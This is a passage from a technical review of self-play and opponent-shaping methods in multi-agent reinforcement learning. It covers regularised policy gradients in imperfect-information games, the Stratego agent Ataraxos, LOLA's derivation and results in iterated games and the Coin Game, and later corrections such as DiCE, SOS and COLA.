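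$$\pi_{k+1}(a) \propto \big[\pi_k(a)\,\rho(a)^{ts}\,e^{s\,q(a)}\big]^{1/(1+ts)}.$$

With a uniform magnet, each update adds a little preference for actions with high payoffs and shrinks the existing preferences, by about 1% at $s = t = 0.1$. This steady shrinkage stops the players from cycling.

Sokota and colleagues showed that, with exact feedback, their algorithm's error shrinks by a constant factor per step as it converges to a quantal response equilibrium, in which players favour better actions without always choosing the best one. In games small enough to store in a table, the algorithm was competitive with counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), the standard method for solving poker-like games. Its current policy was good enough to use directly, whereas CFR needs to average its policies over the whole run.

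PPO, the method behind MAPPO, has terms similar to those in this formula. It is trained to increase reward while limiting the size of its updates, and it usually includes an entropy bonus, which acts much like a uniform magnet. Researchers had mostly used PPO as a weak baseline in games with hidden information. In *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025) tested whether it is actually weak in these games.

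Their measure was exploitability. For a pair of policies $\pi = (\pi_1, \pi_2)$, where $J$ is player 1's expected payoff,

$$\mathrm{expl}(\pi) = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big(\max_{\pi_1'} J(\pi_1', \pi_2) - \min_{\pi_2'} J(\pi_1, \pi_2')\Big).$$

Exploitability measures how much players lose on average to opponents who reply perfectly. In rock-paper-scissors it is 1 for two players who always choose rock and 0 for two who choose uniformly at random. Computing it exactly requires finding those perfect replies, so most earlier studies used tiny games or played agents against one another. Head-to-head results can mislead when strategies are non-transitive, as they are in rock-paper-scissors. Rudolph and colleagues wrote code that quickly computes exact exploitability in five larger games: a version of Liar's Dice, plus two versions each of Hex and noughts and crosses in which players can't see the opponent's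 moves. These games have between 6 million and 27 million distinct situations in which a player must act.

The study compared three general policy gradient methods (PPO, the related PPG, and magnetic mirror descent) with four algorithms designed for zero-sum games: NFSP, PSRO, R-NaD and the CFR-based ESCHER. It tried 50 hyperparameter settings with three random seeds for each of the 35 combinations of game and algorithm. It then reran the best five settings with ten new seeds, so that a lucky tuning run couldn't decide the result. In total, there were 7,000 runs of 10 million steps each.

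None of the four specialised algorithms outperformed the general ones. ESCHER was uncompetitive everywhere. PSRO did poorly in most games, although some of its runs found an exact equilibrium in one version of Hex. NFSP and R-NaD came close in a few cases but usually fell short. PPO, PPG and magnetic mirror descent performed about equally well. The head-to-head matches gave similar results.

The result is strong evidence against the idea that hidden information requires special algorithms, but it doesn't show that self-play works without regularisation. The three winning methods were tuned starting from the entropy setting that had worked for magnetic mirror descent, which is higher than usual for single-agent training. PPO's earlier failures may have come largely from too little regularisation.

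Rudolph and colleagues acknowledge that four of their five games are similar and that they tested only one version of each specialised family. Because some of them also helped develop magnetic mirror descent, they published every run and asked readers to scrutinise the tuning. The training budget of 10 million steps probably matters too, since PSRO has to train a new policy from scratch at each stage and so has little room for many stages.

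Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar (2024), in *A Policy-Gradient Approach to Solving Imperfect-Information Games with Best-Iterate Convergence*, gave the first proof that a policy gradient method in self-play converges to a regularised equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games with hidden information. Best-iterate convergence means that some policy produced during training gets close to the equilibrium, which is a weaker guarantee than one for the final policy.

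### Beating the Stratego champion

The clearest test of damped self-play is Ataraxos, a Stratego agent introduced in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025). It trains against its current self, without a pool of past opponents or averaging of old policies. The main idea is to reduce the regularisation penalty and the size of the updates together during training. Early on, a strong penalty allows large steps and fast learning. Later, small steps keep training stable while a weak penalty lets the policy approach strong play.

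Reducing the penalty too slowly left the agent underdeveloped, while reducing it too fast gave quick early gains but led to a nearly deterministic policy that stopped improving and was often easy to exploit. Ataraxos also uses search during play. It guesses the opponent's hidden pieces with a separate network, plays out candidate moves with its own policy, and uses the results for one more penalised update before choosing a move.

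Ataraxos played 20 games over three weeks against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion and the most decorated player in the game's history. It won 15, lost 1 and drew 4. Niemeijer knew that the agent wouldn't adapt to him and had time to look for weaknesses between games, so the match was a harder test than games against players new to the agent. It still doesn't measure exploitability, because an opponent trained for millions of games against a frozen Ataraxos might find weaknesses that a human can't. At the 2025 world championship, attendees played 40 more games against Ataraxos and won two.

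The training run used 16 GPUs for a week and cost a few thousand dollars. Its computing cost was about 1/500 of DeepNash's, and it used about 1/30 as many games. Part of the saving came from a fast simulator, but the smaller number of games shows that the learning was also more efficient. Agents trained with the same method beat top human players at Barrage, a shorter version of Stratego, and set new records in the cooperative card game Hanabi.

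In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) got a similar result in an online strategy game where players see only part of the map. Their agent trained for seven days on four GPUs with plain policy gradient self-play and a reward based only on winning or losing. It beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18, and ranked first in all ten weekly standings during two months on the public ladder.

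They found that deploying an exponential moving average of the network's weights was consistently better than deploying the latest weights. The moving average blends only recent, similar networks, so it avoids the usual problem of averaging the weights of dissimilar ones, and it may smooth out some of the remaining oscillation. For Ataraxos, the moving average did as well as or better than the latest weights, and varied less between runs.

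These results make opponent pools look less necessary than they did in 2019, though they don't show that AlphaStar could have succeeded without one. StarCraft is a far larger game, and AlphaStar agents trained by self-play alone were forgetful in tests even though they were already penalised for departing from the human-like policy.

### Language models as opponents

*SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) applied self-play to language models to improve their general reasoning rather than their skill at the games. One model plays both sides of noughts and crosses, a three-card poker game and a simple trading negotiation. It writes out its reasoning before each move and earns 1 for a win and −1 for a loss.

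Both sides share a network, so its updates can pull in opposite directions. One seat may also have an advantage. The method keeps a running average return $b_{G,p}$ for each game $G$ and seat $p$, and learns from the difference $R_p - b_{G,p}$. If the first player in noughts and crosses averages +0.4, a win from that seat counts as 0.6 and a win from the other seat as 1.4. Without separate averages, the model's written reasoning shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost nothing, and its average score on reasoning tests fell from 44% to 40%. With them, the score rose from 40% to 47%.

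To compare co-learning with a fixed opponent, the researchers also trained a model against Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, a commercial model that never changed:

| Training step | Win rate against fixed Gemini | Self-play win rate against itself 16 steps earlier |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0% | 52.3% |
| 128 | 37.5% | 51.7% |
| 384 | 62.5% | 50.9% |

Liu and colleagues interpret the rising win rate as a sign that the learner had found a fixed opponent's weaknesses, and the steady one as a sign that it was constantly challenged. Neither is conclusive alone, because a win rate can also rise through ordinary learning, and a model that was cycling through the same strategies or had stopped improving could also win about half its games against a recent copy.

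The results outside the training games are better evidence. Training against fixed models improved reasoning early and then levelled off, while self-play kept improving it. Training against random moves made the model collapse. Self-play on all three games raised a 4-billion-parameter model's average on eight reasoning tests from 34.0% to 44.5%, compared with 39.7% after imitating 25,000 games by a stronger model. Models with more prior training gained only 1 to 2 points.

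Gains in game-playing ability are harder to judge. The self-play model won 59.5% of the time on average against Gemini 2.0 Flash across six games, three of which it hadn't trained on. An instruction-tuned model won 57.6% and did better than the self-play model at the negotiation game, winning 46.2% to its 33.2%. The runs lasted only 400 updates and used no pool of past opponents or test of exploitability, so they don't show whether the models would forget strategies or cycle between them with longer training.

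Pools of past opponents and regularisation penalties both depend on the game being zero-sum. In a two-player zero-sum game, all equilibria have the same value, so finding any one of them is enough. In the stag hunt, two learners that start at 50/50 drift towards hare. A penalty for leaving 50/50 is zero at that point, so it doesn't change their initial direction. In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, a pool full of past defectors makes defection the best reply.

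## LOLA and differentiating through the opponent's update, 2017

Even with opponent pools and regularisation penalties, each naive learner still computes its gradient as if the other agent's policy were fixed, although that policy is about to change too. Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA), which Foerster and colleagues developed at OpenAI and the University of Oxford, changes the gradient to account for how the learner's own policy will affect the opponent's next update. The learner can then adjust its policy to steer that update in its favour.

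Researchers now call this opponent shaping, which means choosing one's own behaviour or updates to steer how another agent learns. Suppose two shops set prices with learning algorithms, and one shop instantly matches every price cut. The other shop's algorithm then learns to stop cutting prices, because cuts bring in no extra customers. As in this case, shaping can benefit both players while harming everyone else. Zhao, Grosse and colleagues point out in *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2022) that pricing algorithms that learned to reciprocate in this way would in effect be colluding.

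The idea predates LOLA. *Non-myopic learning in repeated stochastic games* (2014) credits Littman and Stone (2001) with "leader" strategies, in which a player does its part in a target outcome as long as the other player does too, and retaliates so that a player who deviates gains nothing. In 2010 Zhang and Lesser had learners predict each other's next gradient step, but only to respond to it. In 2016 Luke Metz and colleagues stabilised image-generating networks by differentiating through several updates of the opposing network. Their method needed an end-to-end differentiable loss function, which is rarely available in reinforcement learning. *COLA* (Willi, Letcher and colleagues, 2022) credits LOLA as the first work to use opponent shaping explicitly.

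### Deriving the rule

A naive learner climbs its return $V^1(\theta^1, \theta^2)$ at the players' current weights. A LOLA learner instead climbs the return it would get after the opponent has taken one naive step:

$$V^1(\theta^1, \theta^2 + \Delta\theta^2), \qquad \Delta\theta^2 = \eta\, \nabla_{\theta^2} V^2(\theta^1, \theta^2),$$

where $\eta$ is the opponent's assumed step size. The opponent's step depends on $\theta^1$, because what player 2 learns depends on how player 1 plays. This dependence is what player 1 can exploit.

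If the opponent's step is small, a first-order Taylor expansion approximates player 1's return after that step as

$$V^1 + \nabla_{\theta^2} V^1 \cdot \Delta\theta^2,$$

where $V^1$ and its gradient take their values at the current weights.

The second term is the opponent's step multiplied by the effect of such a step on player 1's return. Now substitute the naive step for $\Delta\theta^2$ and differentiate with respect to $\theta^1$. Both factors in the second term depend on $\theta^1$, so the product rule gives three terms in all, which Letcher, Foerster and colleagues (2018), in *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games*, set out in full:

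$$\nabla_{\theta^1} V^1 \;+\; \eta\,(\nabla_{\theta^1}\nabla_{\theta^2} V^2)\,\nabla_{\theta^2} V^1 \;+\; \eta\,(\nabla_{\theta^1}\nabla_{\theta^2} V^1)\,\nabla_{\theta^2} V^2.$$

Foerster and colleagues dropped the last term. With $\delta$ as player 1's own step size, their published rule is

$$\theta^1 \leftarrow \theta^1 + \delta\,\nabla_{\theta^1} V^1 + \delta\eta\,(\nabla_{\theta^1}\nabla_{\theta^2} V^2)\,\nabla_{\theta^2} V^1.$$

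The term with $\delta$ alone is the naive update. In the added term, $\nabla_{\theta^2} V^1$ gives how much player 1 would gain from a small increase in each of player 2's weights. The matrix $\nabla_{\theta^1}\nabla_{\theta^2} V^2$ has a row for each of player 1's weights and a column for each of player 2's, and each entry gives how much one component of player 2's gradient changes when player 1 changes one weight. The product of the two shows how player 1 can change its policy so that player 2's learning step raises player 1's rewards. OpenAI's *Learning to model other minds* (2017) explains this product with two agents, Alice and Bob. When $\eta = 0$, player 2 doesn't learn, and the rule reduces to naive learning.

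The dropped term adapts player 1's policy to player 2's upcoming update but does not shape that update. Foerster and colleagues omitted it to study the shaping effect and left its influence for future work. In any two-player zero-sum game, the dropped term and the shaping term are identical, because $V^2 = -V^1$ and the minus sign only moves from one factor to the other, so the two terms can differ only in general-sum games.

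To use the rule, player 1 needs player 2's weights, rewards, learning rule and step size. A researcher who trains both agents in one program has easy access to these, but it is a strong assumption that two companies whose products interact would have them for each other's agents.

*Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping* (2026) generalizes LOLA's derivation. If an opponent has any internal state that changes in response to player 1, player 1's gradient splits into a direct term and a shaping term. In LOLA this state is the opponent's weights, but it could also be the opponent's beliefs.

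### Matching pennies

In the $xy$ game, where player 1's return is $xy$ and player 2's is $-xy$, player 1's naive gradient is $y$. Player 1 gains from an increase in $y$ at the rate $x$, and the mixed derivative of player 2's return is −1, since player 2's gradient is $-x$. The extra term is therefore $-\eta x$. By the same calculation for player 2, the updates are

$$x' = x + \delta\,(y - \eta x), \qquad y' = y - \delta\,(x + \eta y).$$

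When both step sizes are 0.1, this is the extragradient update, and the squared distance from equilibrium changes by a factor of

$$(1 - \delta\eta)^2 + \delta^2 = 0.9901$$

per step. Take the pair that starts at $x = 0.4$, $y = 0$. A naive player 1 has a gradient of zero and stays put, while a LOLA player 1 moves to 0.396. Its bias towards heads costs nothing against the current opponent, but it is about to teach player 2 to show tails.

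Keeping all three terms doubles the inward pull to $-2\eta x$, which lowers the factor to 0.9704. After 100 steps, the pair is 0.09 from the equilibrium instead of 0.24.

The updates also match the penalised ones from the last section, with $\eta$ as the penalty's strength. But in the version of the game where both players show heads 75% of the time at equilibrium, the penalty still pulled them towards 50/50. LOLA's extra term in that version is proportional to the player's distance from 75%, so it pulls towards the equilibrium without re-centring.

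Both players need to use the rule for this to work well. If only player 1 uses it and all step sizes are again 0.1, the outward drift from player 2's naive steps exactly cancels the inward pull, and the players keep circling. They spiral inwards only if player 1 assumes its opponent's step size is larger than its own.

### The prisoner's dilemma, with and without memory

In the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, let $p$ and $q$ be the players' probabilities of cooperating. With the payoffs used so far, the four outcomes add up to

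$$V^1 = 2q - p - 2, \qquad V^2 = 2p - q - 2.$$

Player 1 would gain if player 2 cooperated more, since $\partial V^1/\partial q = 2$. But player 2's gradient is −1 whatever player 1 does, so the mixed derivative is zero. The extra term therefore vanishes and LOLA equals naive learning, which ends in mutual defection. Player 1 can't influence what player 2 learns because its policy can't respond to anything player 2 does.

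A second round is enough to change this. Suppose player 2 cooperates with probability $q$ in the first round. In the second round, player 1 cooperates with probability $c$ if player 2 cooperated and $d$ if it defected. All other moves stay fixed. The derivatives that matter are

$$\frac{\partial V^2}{\partial q} = -1 + 2\gamma(c - d), \qquad \frac{\partial V^1}{\partial c} = -\gamma q, \qquad \frac{\partial V^1}{\partial d} = -\gamma(1-q).$$

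A naive player 1 lowers both $c$ and $d$, because cooperating in the last round only costs it points. For a LOLA player 1, the mixed derivatives of $V^2$ are $2\gamma$ for $c$ and $-2\gamma$ for $d$. Player 1 gains from a rise in $q$ at the rate $2 - \gamma(c-d)$. The rule therefore adds

$$2\gamma\eta\,\big(2 - \gamma(c-d)\big)$$

to the gradient for $c$ and subtracts the same amount from the gradient for $d$. When all three probabilities start at 0.5, $c$ rises as long as $\eta$ is above 1/8. The extra term rewards player 1 for making its cooperation conditional, since that changes what player 2 learns.

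The table shows the two players with $\gamma = 0.96$ and $\delta = 0.1$. Player 2 is naive and takes steps of size 0.25, and player 1 uses the same value for $\eta$.

| Updates | $c$ | $d$ | $c - d$ | Player 2's $q$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.36 | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.20 | 0.41 | 0.09 |
| 3 | 0.68 | 0.03 | 0.65 | 0.04 |
| 4 | 0.74 | 0.00 | 0.74 | 0.10 |

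Player 2 first learns to defect. Once $c - d$ passes 0.52, the threshold for reciprocity worked out earlier, cooperating increases player 2's return and $q$ starts to rise. If player 1 is naive in the same example, $c - d$ never exceeds 0.43, and player 2 stops cooperating permanently.

The dropped term couldn't have done this alone. It would make player 1 respond to the value of $q$ it expects after player 2's step. That value is still a probability, so cooperating in the last round would still lower player 1's score. This fits an experiment by Letcher and colleagues, in which learners that predicted each other's steps without shaping them mostly defected in the full iterated game.

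The size of $\eta$ also matters in the full game. Zhao and colleagues found that, starting from nearly random policies, LOLA with a large enough $\eta$ always moves towards tit-for-tat, which cooperates only if the opponent has just cooperated. A naive learner found tit-for-tat only when its starting policy was already close to it.

### Estimating the extra term from play

For a memory-one policy, the mixed-derivative matrix has 25 entries, which can be computed exactly from the formula for the return. With a neural network there is no such formula, so agents have to estimate the matrix from sampled games. Foerster and colleagues extended the policy gradient to do this.

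The two players choose their actions independently, given what each has seen. So the probability of an episode is a product of one factor from player 1's policy, another from player 2's, and a third from the environment. Differentiating once with respect to each player's weights turns the product into

$$\nabla_{\theta^1}\nabla_{\theta^2} V^2 = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r^2_t \Big(\sum_{l \le t} \nabla_{\theta^1}\log \pi^1(a^1_l \mid s_l)\Big)\Big(\sum_{l \le t} \nabla_{\theta^2}\log \pi^2(a^2_l \mid s_l)\Big)^{\!\top}\Big].$$

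Each of player 2's rewards counts towards every pair of moves, one by each player, that came no later than the reward. The remaining factor, $\nabla_{\theta^2} V^1$, is a standard policy gradient for player 2's weights, but with player 1's rewards. An implementation can avoid storing the matrix by multiplying by $\nabla_{\theta^2} V^1$ inside the sum, which leaves one number per step for each episode.

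The estimate is correct on average but noisy. In the one-shot prisoner's dilemma with both players cooperating half the time, the four outcomes are equally likely and give estimates of −4 (both cooperate), 0 (only player 1 cooperates), 12 (only player 2 cooperates) and −8 (both defect). These average to zero, the correct value, but their standard deviation is about 7.5, twice that of the naive gradient's estimate. Averaged over a batch of 4,000 episodes, the standard error is still about 0.12. Longer games add more terms to both sums, which adds noise. OpenAI listed this among the method's drawbacks, noting that LOLA worked best with large batches and complete episodes, which take a lot of memory and computing.

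Foerster and colleagues also removed the need to see the opponent's weights. Player 1 watches player 2's actions and fits a model policy to them by maximum likelihood:

$$\hat\theta^2 = \arg\max_{\theta^2} \sum_t \log \pi_{\theta^2}(a^2_t \mid s_t).$$

It then uses $\hat\theta^2$ in place of $\theta^2$ in the rule, and keeps refitting to the latest data as player 2 changes. The model can match the opponent's behaviour, but it can't recover the opponent's actual weights. Reordering the 32 hidden units of a network, for instance, gives about $10^{35}$ sets of weights with identical behaviour. The difference in weights matters because the next gradient step depends on the weights themselves. Player 1 also still has to know the opponent's rewards.

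### Results in the iterated games

The main experiments used memory-one policies in the iterated prisoner's dilemma and iterated matching pennies, with 50 training runs per setting. In each run, both players used the same learning rule. "Exact" learners computed derivatives from the formula for the return, and "sampled" learners estimated them from play.

| | Naive, exact | LOLA, exact | Naive, sampled | LOLA, sampled |
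|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma: tit-for-tat | 20.8% | 81.0% | 20.0% | 66.4% |
| Prisoner's dilemma: reward per round | −1.98 | −1.06 | −1.98 | −1.17 |
| Matching pennies: equilibrium play | 0.0% | 98.8% | 13.2% | 93.2% |
| Matching pennies: standard deviation of reward | 0.37 | 0.02 | 0.19 | 0.06 |

Pairs of LOLA agents scored close to −1 per round, the payoff for full cooperation, while pairs of naive learners scored almost exactly −2, the payoff for mutual defection. The researchers had not built reciprocity into the learning rule, and *AI Finds A Way* (2026) reports that they were surprised when the agents rediscovered tit-for-tat.

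The tit-for-tat percentages presumably measure how closely the policies resemble tit-for-tat, with constant defection scoring around 20%, so LOLA's 81.0% doesn't mean that 81% of runs cooperated. If a fifth of the naive pairs had ended up at mutual tit-for-tat, the average reward for naive learners would be about −1.8. The reported average of −1.98, with a standard deviation of 0.14, is what one cooperating run in 50 would produce. The rewards are easier to interpret, and Zhao and colleagues reproduced the overall pattern with the same kind of policy. Naive learners defected, and LOLA learners found tit-for-tat.

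In matching pennies, the naive learners ended up with nearly deterministic strategies that the next opponent could easily exploit, and their rewards swung widely. LOLA learners settled on playing heads and tails equally often. Foerster and colleagues suggest that a LOLA learner gives up the immediate gain from exploiting a biased opponent because doing so would leave it open to exploitation after the opponent's next step, much as in the $xy$ game.

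### Which learning rule does better?

These results only show what happens when both players use LOLA, but a self-interested designer would also want to know how well it does against other learners. Foerster and colleagues ran a round-robin tournament in which exact LOLA played four learners from earlier research for 1,000 episodes of 200 rounds: independent Q-learning, Q-learning over joint actions, policy hill-climbing (which gradually shifts probability to the action with the highest estimated value), and a version of Win or Learn Fast. LOLA had the highest average return in the prisoner's dilemma and ranked near the middle in matching pennies. None of these opponents updates by exactly the gradient step that LOLA assumes, so LOLA can do well even when that assumption is wrong, at least in the prisoner's dilemma.

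They then looked for an arms race. If LOLA gains by anticipating a naive learner, perhaps another rule could gain by anticipating LOLA. Second-order LOLA assumes that the opponent is itself using LOLA. Its update contains third derivatives, which are very noisy to estimate from samples, so the test used exact derivatives in the prisoner's dilemma. The table gives each pair's average reward per round, with player 1's first:

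| | Player 2 naive | Player 2 LOLA | Player 2 second-order LOLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 naive | −1.99, −1.99 | −1.54, −1.28 | −1.46, −1.46 |
| Player 1 LOLA | −1.28, −1.54 | −1.04, −1.04 | −1.14, −1.17 |

Switching from naive learning to LOLA raises a player's reward from −1.99 to −1.28 against a naive opponent, and from −1.54 to −1.04 against a LOLA opponent, so LOLA is the better of the two rules against either opponent. The naive opponent's reward also rises, from −1.99 to −1.54, but by less than the LOLA learner's.

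Second-order LOLA scores worse than first-order LOLA, with −1.17 instead of −1.04 against a LOLA opponent and −1.46 instead of −1.28 against a naive one. *Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents* (2024) reports similar scores for the first-order pairings. LOLA scores −1.30 and its naive opponent −1.52, while two LOLA learners score −1.09 each.

Foerster and colleagues took this as a sign that a pair of LOLA learners is stable, at least among rules that follow local gradients. They tested only one such refinement, in one game. They also warned that an adversary using a global search might exploit LOLA. Later methods that plan over the opponent's whole learning run did exploit it.

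### The Coin Game

In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, cooperating and defecting are each a single action, which is not true of most real situations. *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning* (Lerer and Peysakhovich, 2017) introduced the Coin Game to remove this simplification. A red player and a blue player move around a grid, 5 by 5 in the original, where red and blue coins appear at random. A player earns 1 point for collecting a coin of either colour, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2 points.

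To see the dilemma, consider two coins, one of each colour, and suppose that when both players go for a coin, each gets it half the time. The players' average points are then:

| | Blue takes only blue coins | Blue takes any coin |
|---|---|---|
| Red takes only red coins | 1, 1 | −0.5, 1.5 |
| Red takes any coin | 1.5, −0.5 | 0, 0 |

Taking every coin earns half a point more whatever the other player does, but two greedy players end up with nothing. The outcomes rank as they do in the prisoner's dilemma, but here cooperating takes many moves, and the agents first have to learn how to walk to a coin.

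Reciprocating is also harder because the board shows where the players and coins are, but not who took the last coin, so a player without memory can't tell whether the other one has been cooperating. Lerer and Peysakhovich note that cooperation is impossible to maintain under these conditions. In their experiments, players that learned only from their own points took coins of every colour and averaged 2 points a game, while players rewarded for the sum of both scores averaged 68.

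One solution was to build reciprocity into the agent, which has one policy trained to cooperate and another trained to be selfish. While playing, it estimates how much its partner has gained by departing from the cooperative policy. When the total gets too high, it plays selfishly long enough for the partner to lose more than it gained. A new learner trained against this fixed agent came to cooperate, so the agent shaped its opponent through behaviour alone.

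Foerster and colleagues trained ten pairs of agents per method on the coin game, using sampled gradients. Each agent had a recurrent network with 32 hidden units, which let it keep a memory of earlier steps. Naive learners picked up coins of both colours without preference. About 80% of the coins that LOLA agents collected were their own colour, compared with about 60% when they used opponent modelling instead of the opponent's true weights.

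If a share $f$ of the coins goes to players of the matching colour, the two players together earn $1 - 2(1 - f) = 2f - 1$ points per coin. An 80% share earns 60% of the points per coin that full cooperation would, and a 60% share earns only 20%. So replacing the opponent's weights with a model lost most of the benefit, and it also made training less stable.

The original Coin Game numbers are also less reliable than those for the matrix games. When both players reached a coin at the same time, the published code always gave it to red. Zhao and colleagues fixed this and other bugs, which they say make the original results irreproducible. The direction of the result may well be right, but the 80% and 60% figures come from a game that slightly favored red.

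Even the version with opponent modelling relied on information that a real rival might hide. The opponent's exact gain from each coin is known from the Coin Game's rules, and the two agents had the same type of network. OpenAI's announcement left the problem of inferring an opponent's rewards and network design from its observed learning to future work.

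## Corrections to LOLA, 2018 to 2026

LOLA's published rule had several faults, and researchers have mostly fixed them one at a time. Its gradient estimates were so noisy that it needed batches of about 4,000 episodes. It could push players away from an equilibrium they had already reached. It treated every opponent as a naive learner, even when the opponent was also using LOLA. Two networks that played identically could also learn different policies from the same update rule.

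### Second derivatives from sampled games

LOLA uses a second derivative to measure how player 1's weights change player 2's gradient. Deep learning libraries compute derivatives automatically, but only for quantities with an explicit formula in the weights. A reward from a sampled game has no such formula, because the weights only affect how likely that game was. The usual workaround is to differentiate $r \log \pi(a)$, the reward times the log-probability of the action. Its first derivative gives the correct policy gradient, but its second derivative is wrong.

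Suppose a player shows heads with probability $p$ and earns 1 for heads and nothing for tails. The expected reward is $p$, so its second derivative is zero. The second derivative of the formula $r \log p$ is $-1/p^2$ on heads and zero on tails, which averages to −2 at $p = 0.5$. The error is worse for LOLA because the two-player formula, $r(\log \pi^1 + \log \pi^2)$, has no term that contains both players' weights. The mixed derivative is therefore zero, and the shaping term disappears.

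Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2018), in *DiCE*, fixed this by multiplying each reward by

$$\exp\big(\tau - \bot(\tau)\big), \qquad \tau = \sum \log \pi(a),$$

where the sum covers every action by either player up to that reward, and $\bot$ tells the library to treat its contents as a constant. The multiplier always equals 1, so the objective is still the return. Its derivative is the multiplier times $\nabla\tau$, and because the multiplier survives, the next derivative also comes out right. In the heads example the two parts are $1/p^2$ and $-1/p^2$, which cancel. With two players, the mixed derivative is the same product of log-probability gradients that LOLA's inventors had worked out by hand.

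Player 1 can then differentiate through the opponent's learning without a Taylor expansion. It copies the opponent's weights, then simulates games and takes a policy gradient step with the copy, repeating these two steps any number of times. It then plays against the updated copy and differentiates its own return through all the updates. In iterated prisoner's dilemmas of 150 rounds, this version (LOLA-DiCE) learned to cooperate using batches of 64 episodes, while the original rule did not learn stably at that batch size. Subtracting a baseline from the rewards was essential for accurate estimates of the derivatives.

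DiCE still relies on the full sampled rewards, which vary a lot between games. *Loaded DiCE* (2019) can replace some of them with a critic's predictions, so the designer can accept some bias in return for less noise.

### The tandem game

Better estimates don't help if the rule itself leads to a bad place. Letcher and colleagues showed this with two riders facing opposite ways on a tandem bicycle, who push with forces $x$ and $y$. Each wants the forces to cancel but would also like to pedal forwards, so their losses (negative returns) are

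$$L^1 = (x+y)^2 - 2x, \qquad L^2 = (x+y)^2 - 2y.$$

Both gradients are zero whenever $x + y = 1$, and the riders' losses then add up to zero. Naive learners with small steps settle there, but LOLA learners don't. Suppose both use a step size of 0.1 and start at $x + y = 1$. Rider 1 works out that if it pushes one unit harder, rider 2's next learning step will reduce $y$ by 0.2, which would lower rider 1's loss by about 0.4. So rider 1 pushes harder, and rider 2 does the same for the same reason. They come to rest at $x + y = 4/3$, where their losses average 4/9. Letcher and colleagues call this behaviour "arrogant".

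LOLA can move away from an equilibrium because its shaping term is generally not zero there. Removing this term and restoring the one that LOLA dropped gives LookAhead, which predicts the opponent's step without shaping it. LookAhead stays at equilibria, but its learners mostly defected in the iterated prisoner's dilemma.

Stable Opponent Shaping (SOS) blends the two. Let $\xi$ be the players' stacked loss gradients and $H$ its matrix of derivatives, as before. Let $H_o$ be $H$ with each player's own second derivatives set to zero, and let $\chi$ stack the shaping terms, so that player 1's entry is $(\nabla_{\theta^1}\nabla_{\theta^2}L^2)\,\nabla_{\theta^2}L^1$. With step size $\eta$ for everyone, the players move against

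$$\xi_p = (I - \eta H_o)\,\xi - p\,\eta\,\chi.$$

Setting $p = 0$ gives LookAhead, and $p = 1$ gives LOLA with all three terms. SOS chooses $p$ afresh at every step, as the smaller of two numbers. Write $\xi_0$ for the LookAhead direction. If the shaping term doesn't oppose $\xi_0$, then $p_1 = 1$. Otherwise

$$p_1 = \min\Big\{1,\; \frac{a\,\|\xi_0\|^2}{\eta\,\langle \chi, \xi_0\rangle}\Big\},$$

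with $a$ between 0 and 1, so that shaping can cancel at most a share $a$ of LookAhead's progress. The other number, $p_2$, is $\|\xi\|^2$ when the gradient is shorter than a threshold $b$ and 1 otherwise. It makes shaping fade out near an equilibrium.

In the tandem game, LOLA settles where the LookAhead part of each rider's gradient is 0.53 and the shaping part exactly cancels it. With $a = b = 0.5$, SOS scales the shaping part by $p = 0.5$, which leaves a gradient of 0.27, so both riders ease off. SOS reached the right equilibria in all 300 runs, with an average loss of 0.

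Letcher and colleagues proved that for small enough steps SOS converges to a stable fixed point if it starts nearby and $H$ is invertible at that point. A stable fixed point is roughly a multi-player version of a local minimum, where the joint gradient is zero and the symmetric part of $H$ has no negative eigenvalues. If SOS converges, it converges to a fixed point of the game, and from a random start near a saddle it almost surely escapes. These results hold for any $a$ and $b$ between 0 and 1.

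The guarantees are local and don't favour good fixed points over bad ones, so whether SOS cooperates has to be tested by experiment. In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, SOS matched LOLA, mostly playing tit-for-tat with a loss close to 1 per round. Symplectic gradient adjustment and other methods built for stability mostly defected. The tests of SOS in the two games used exact derivatives and only a few parameters per player.

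### Two LOLA agents that each expect a naive opponent

Earlier work had attributed LOLA's arrogance to each learner's false assumption that the other is naive. Second-order LOLA has the same problem, because two second-order learners also make false assumptions about each other. Willi and colleagues asked what happens when each learner's assumption about the other is correct.

Let $f_1$ and $f_2$ be the players' updates, as functions of both sets of weights. They are consistent if, for all weights,

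$$f_1 = -\eta\,\nabla_{\theta^1} L^1(\theta^1, \theta^2 + f_2), \qquad f_2 = -\eta\,\nabla_{\theta^2} L^2(\theta^1 + f_1, \theta^2).$$

Each player then follows the gradient of its loss after the update that the other will actually make. One can look for a solution by starting from $f_1 = f_2 = 0$ and repeatedly substituting the result into the right-hand side. The first pass gives naive learning, the second gives LOLA, and the third gives second-order LOLA. If this sequence and its derivatives converge, the limit is consistent.

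It doesn't always converge. In the tandem game the updates are linear in $x + y$, and working through the recursion shows that it settles only when $\eta$ is below 3/8. The measurements by Willi and colleagues fit this. Their table gives the squared gap between the two sides of the equations, averaged over random weights:

| Look-ahead rate $\eta$ | LOLA | Third-order LOLA | Sixth-order LOLA |
|---|---|---|---|
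| 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.009 | 0.000002 |
| 0.3 | 2.61 | 2.05 | 0.66 |
| 0.5 | 12.81 | 14.05 | 12.35 |
| 1.0 | 128 | 512 | 131,072 |

Each extra order also requires higher derivatives. Consistent LOLA (COLA) avoids both problems by fitting two neural networks to the equations. Each network takes both players' weights and outputs one player's update. Training draws pairs of weights at random from a region that covers most of the possible policies and uses gradient descent to reduce the gap between the two sides of the equations. This needs only second derivatives. In the tandem game, the gap fell below $10^{-13}$ at every rate in the table. The fitted networks then supply the updates that train the actual players.

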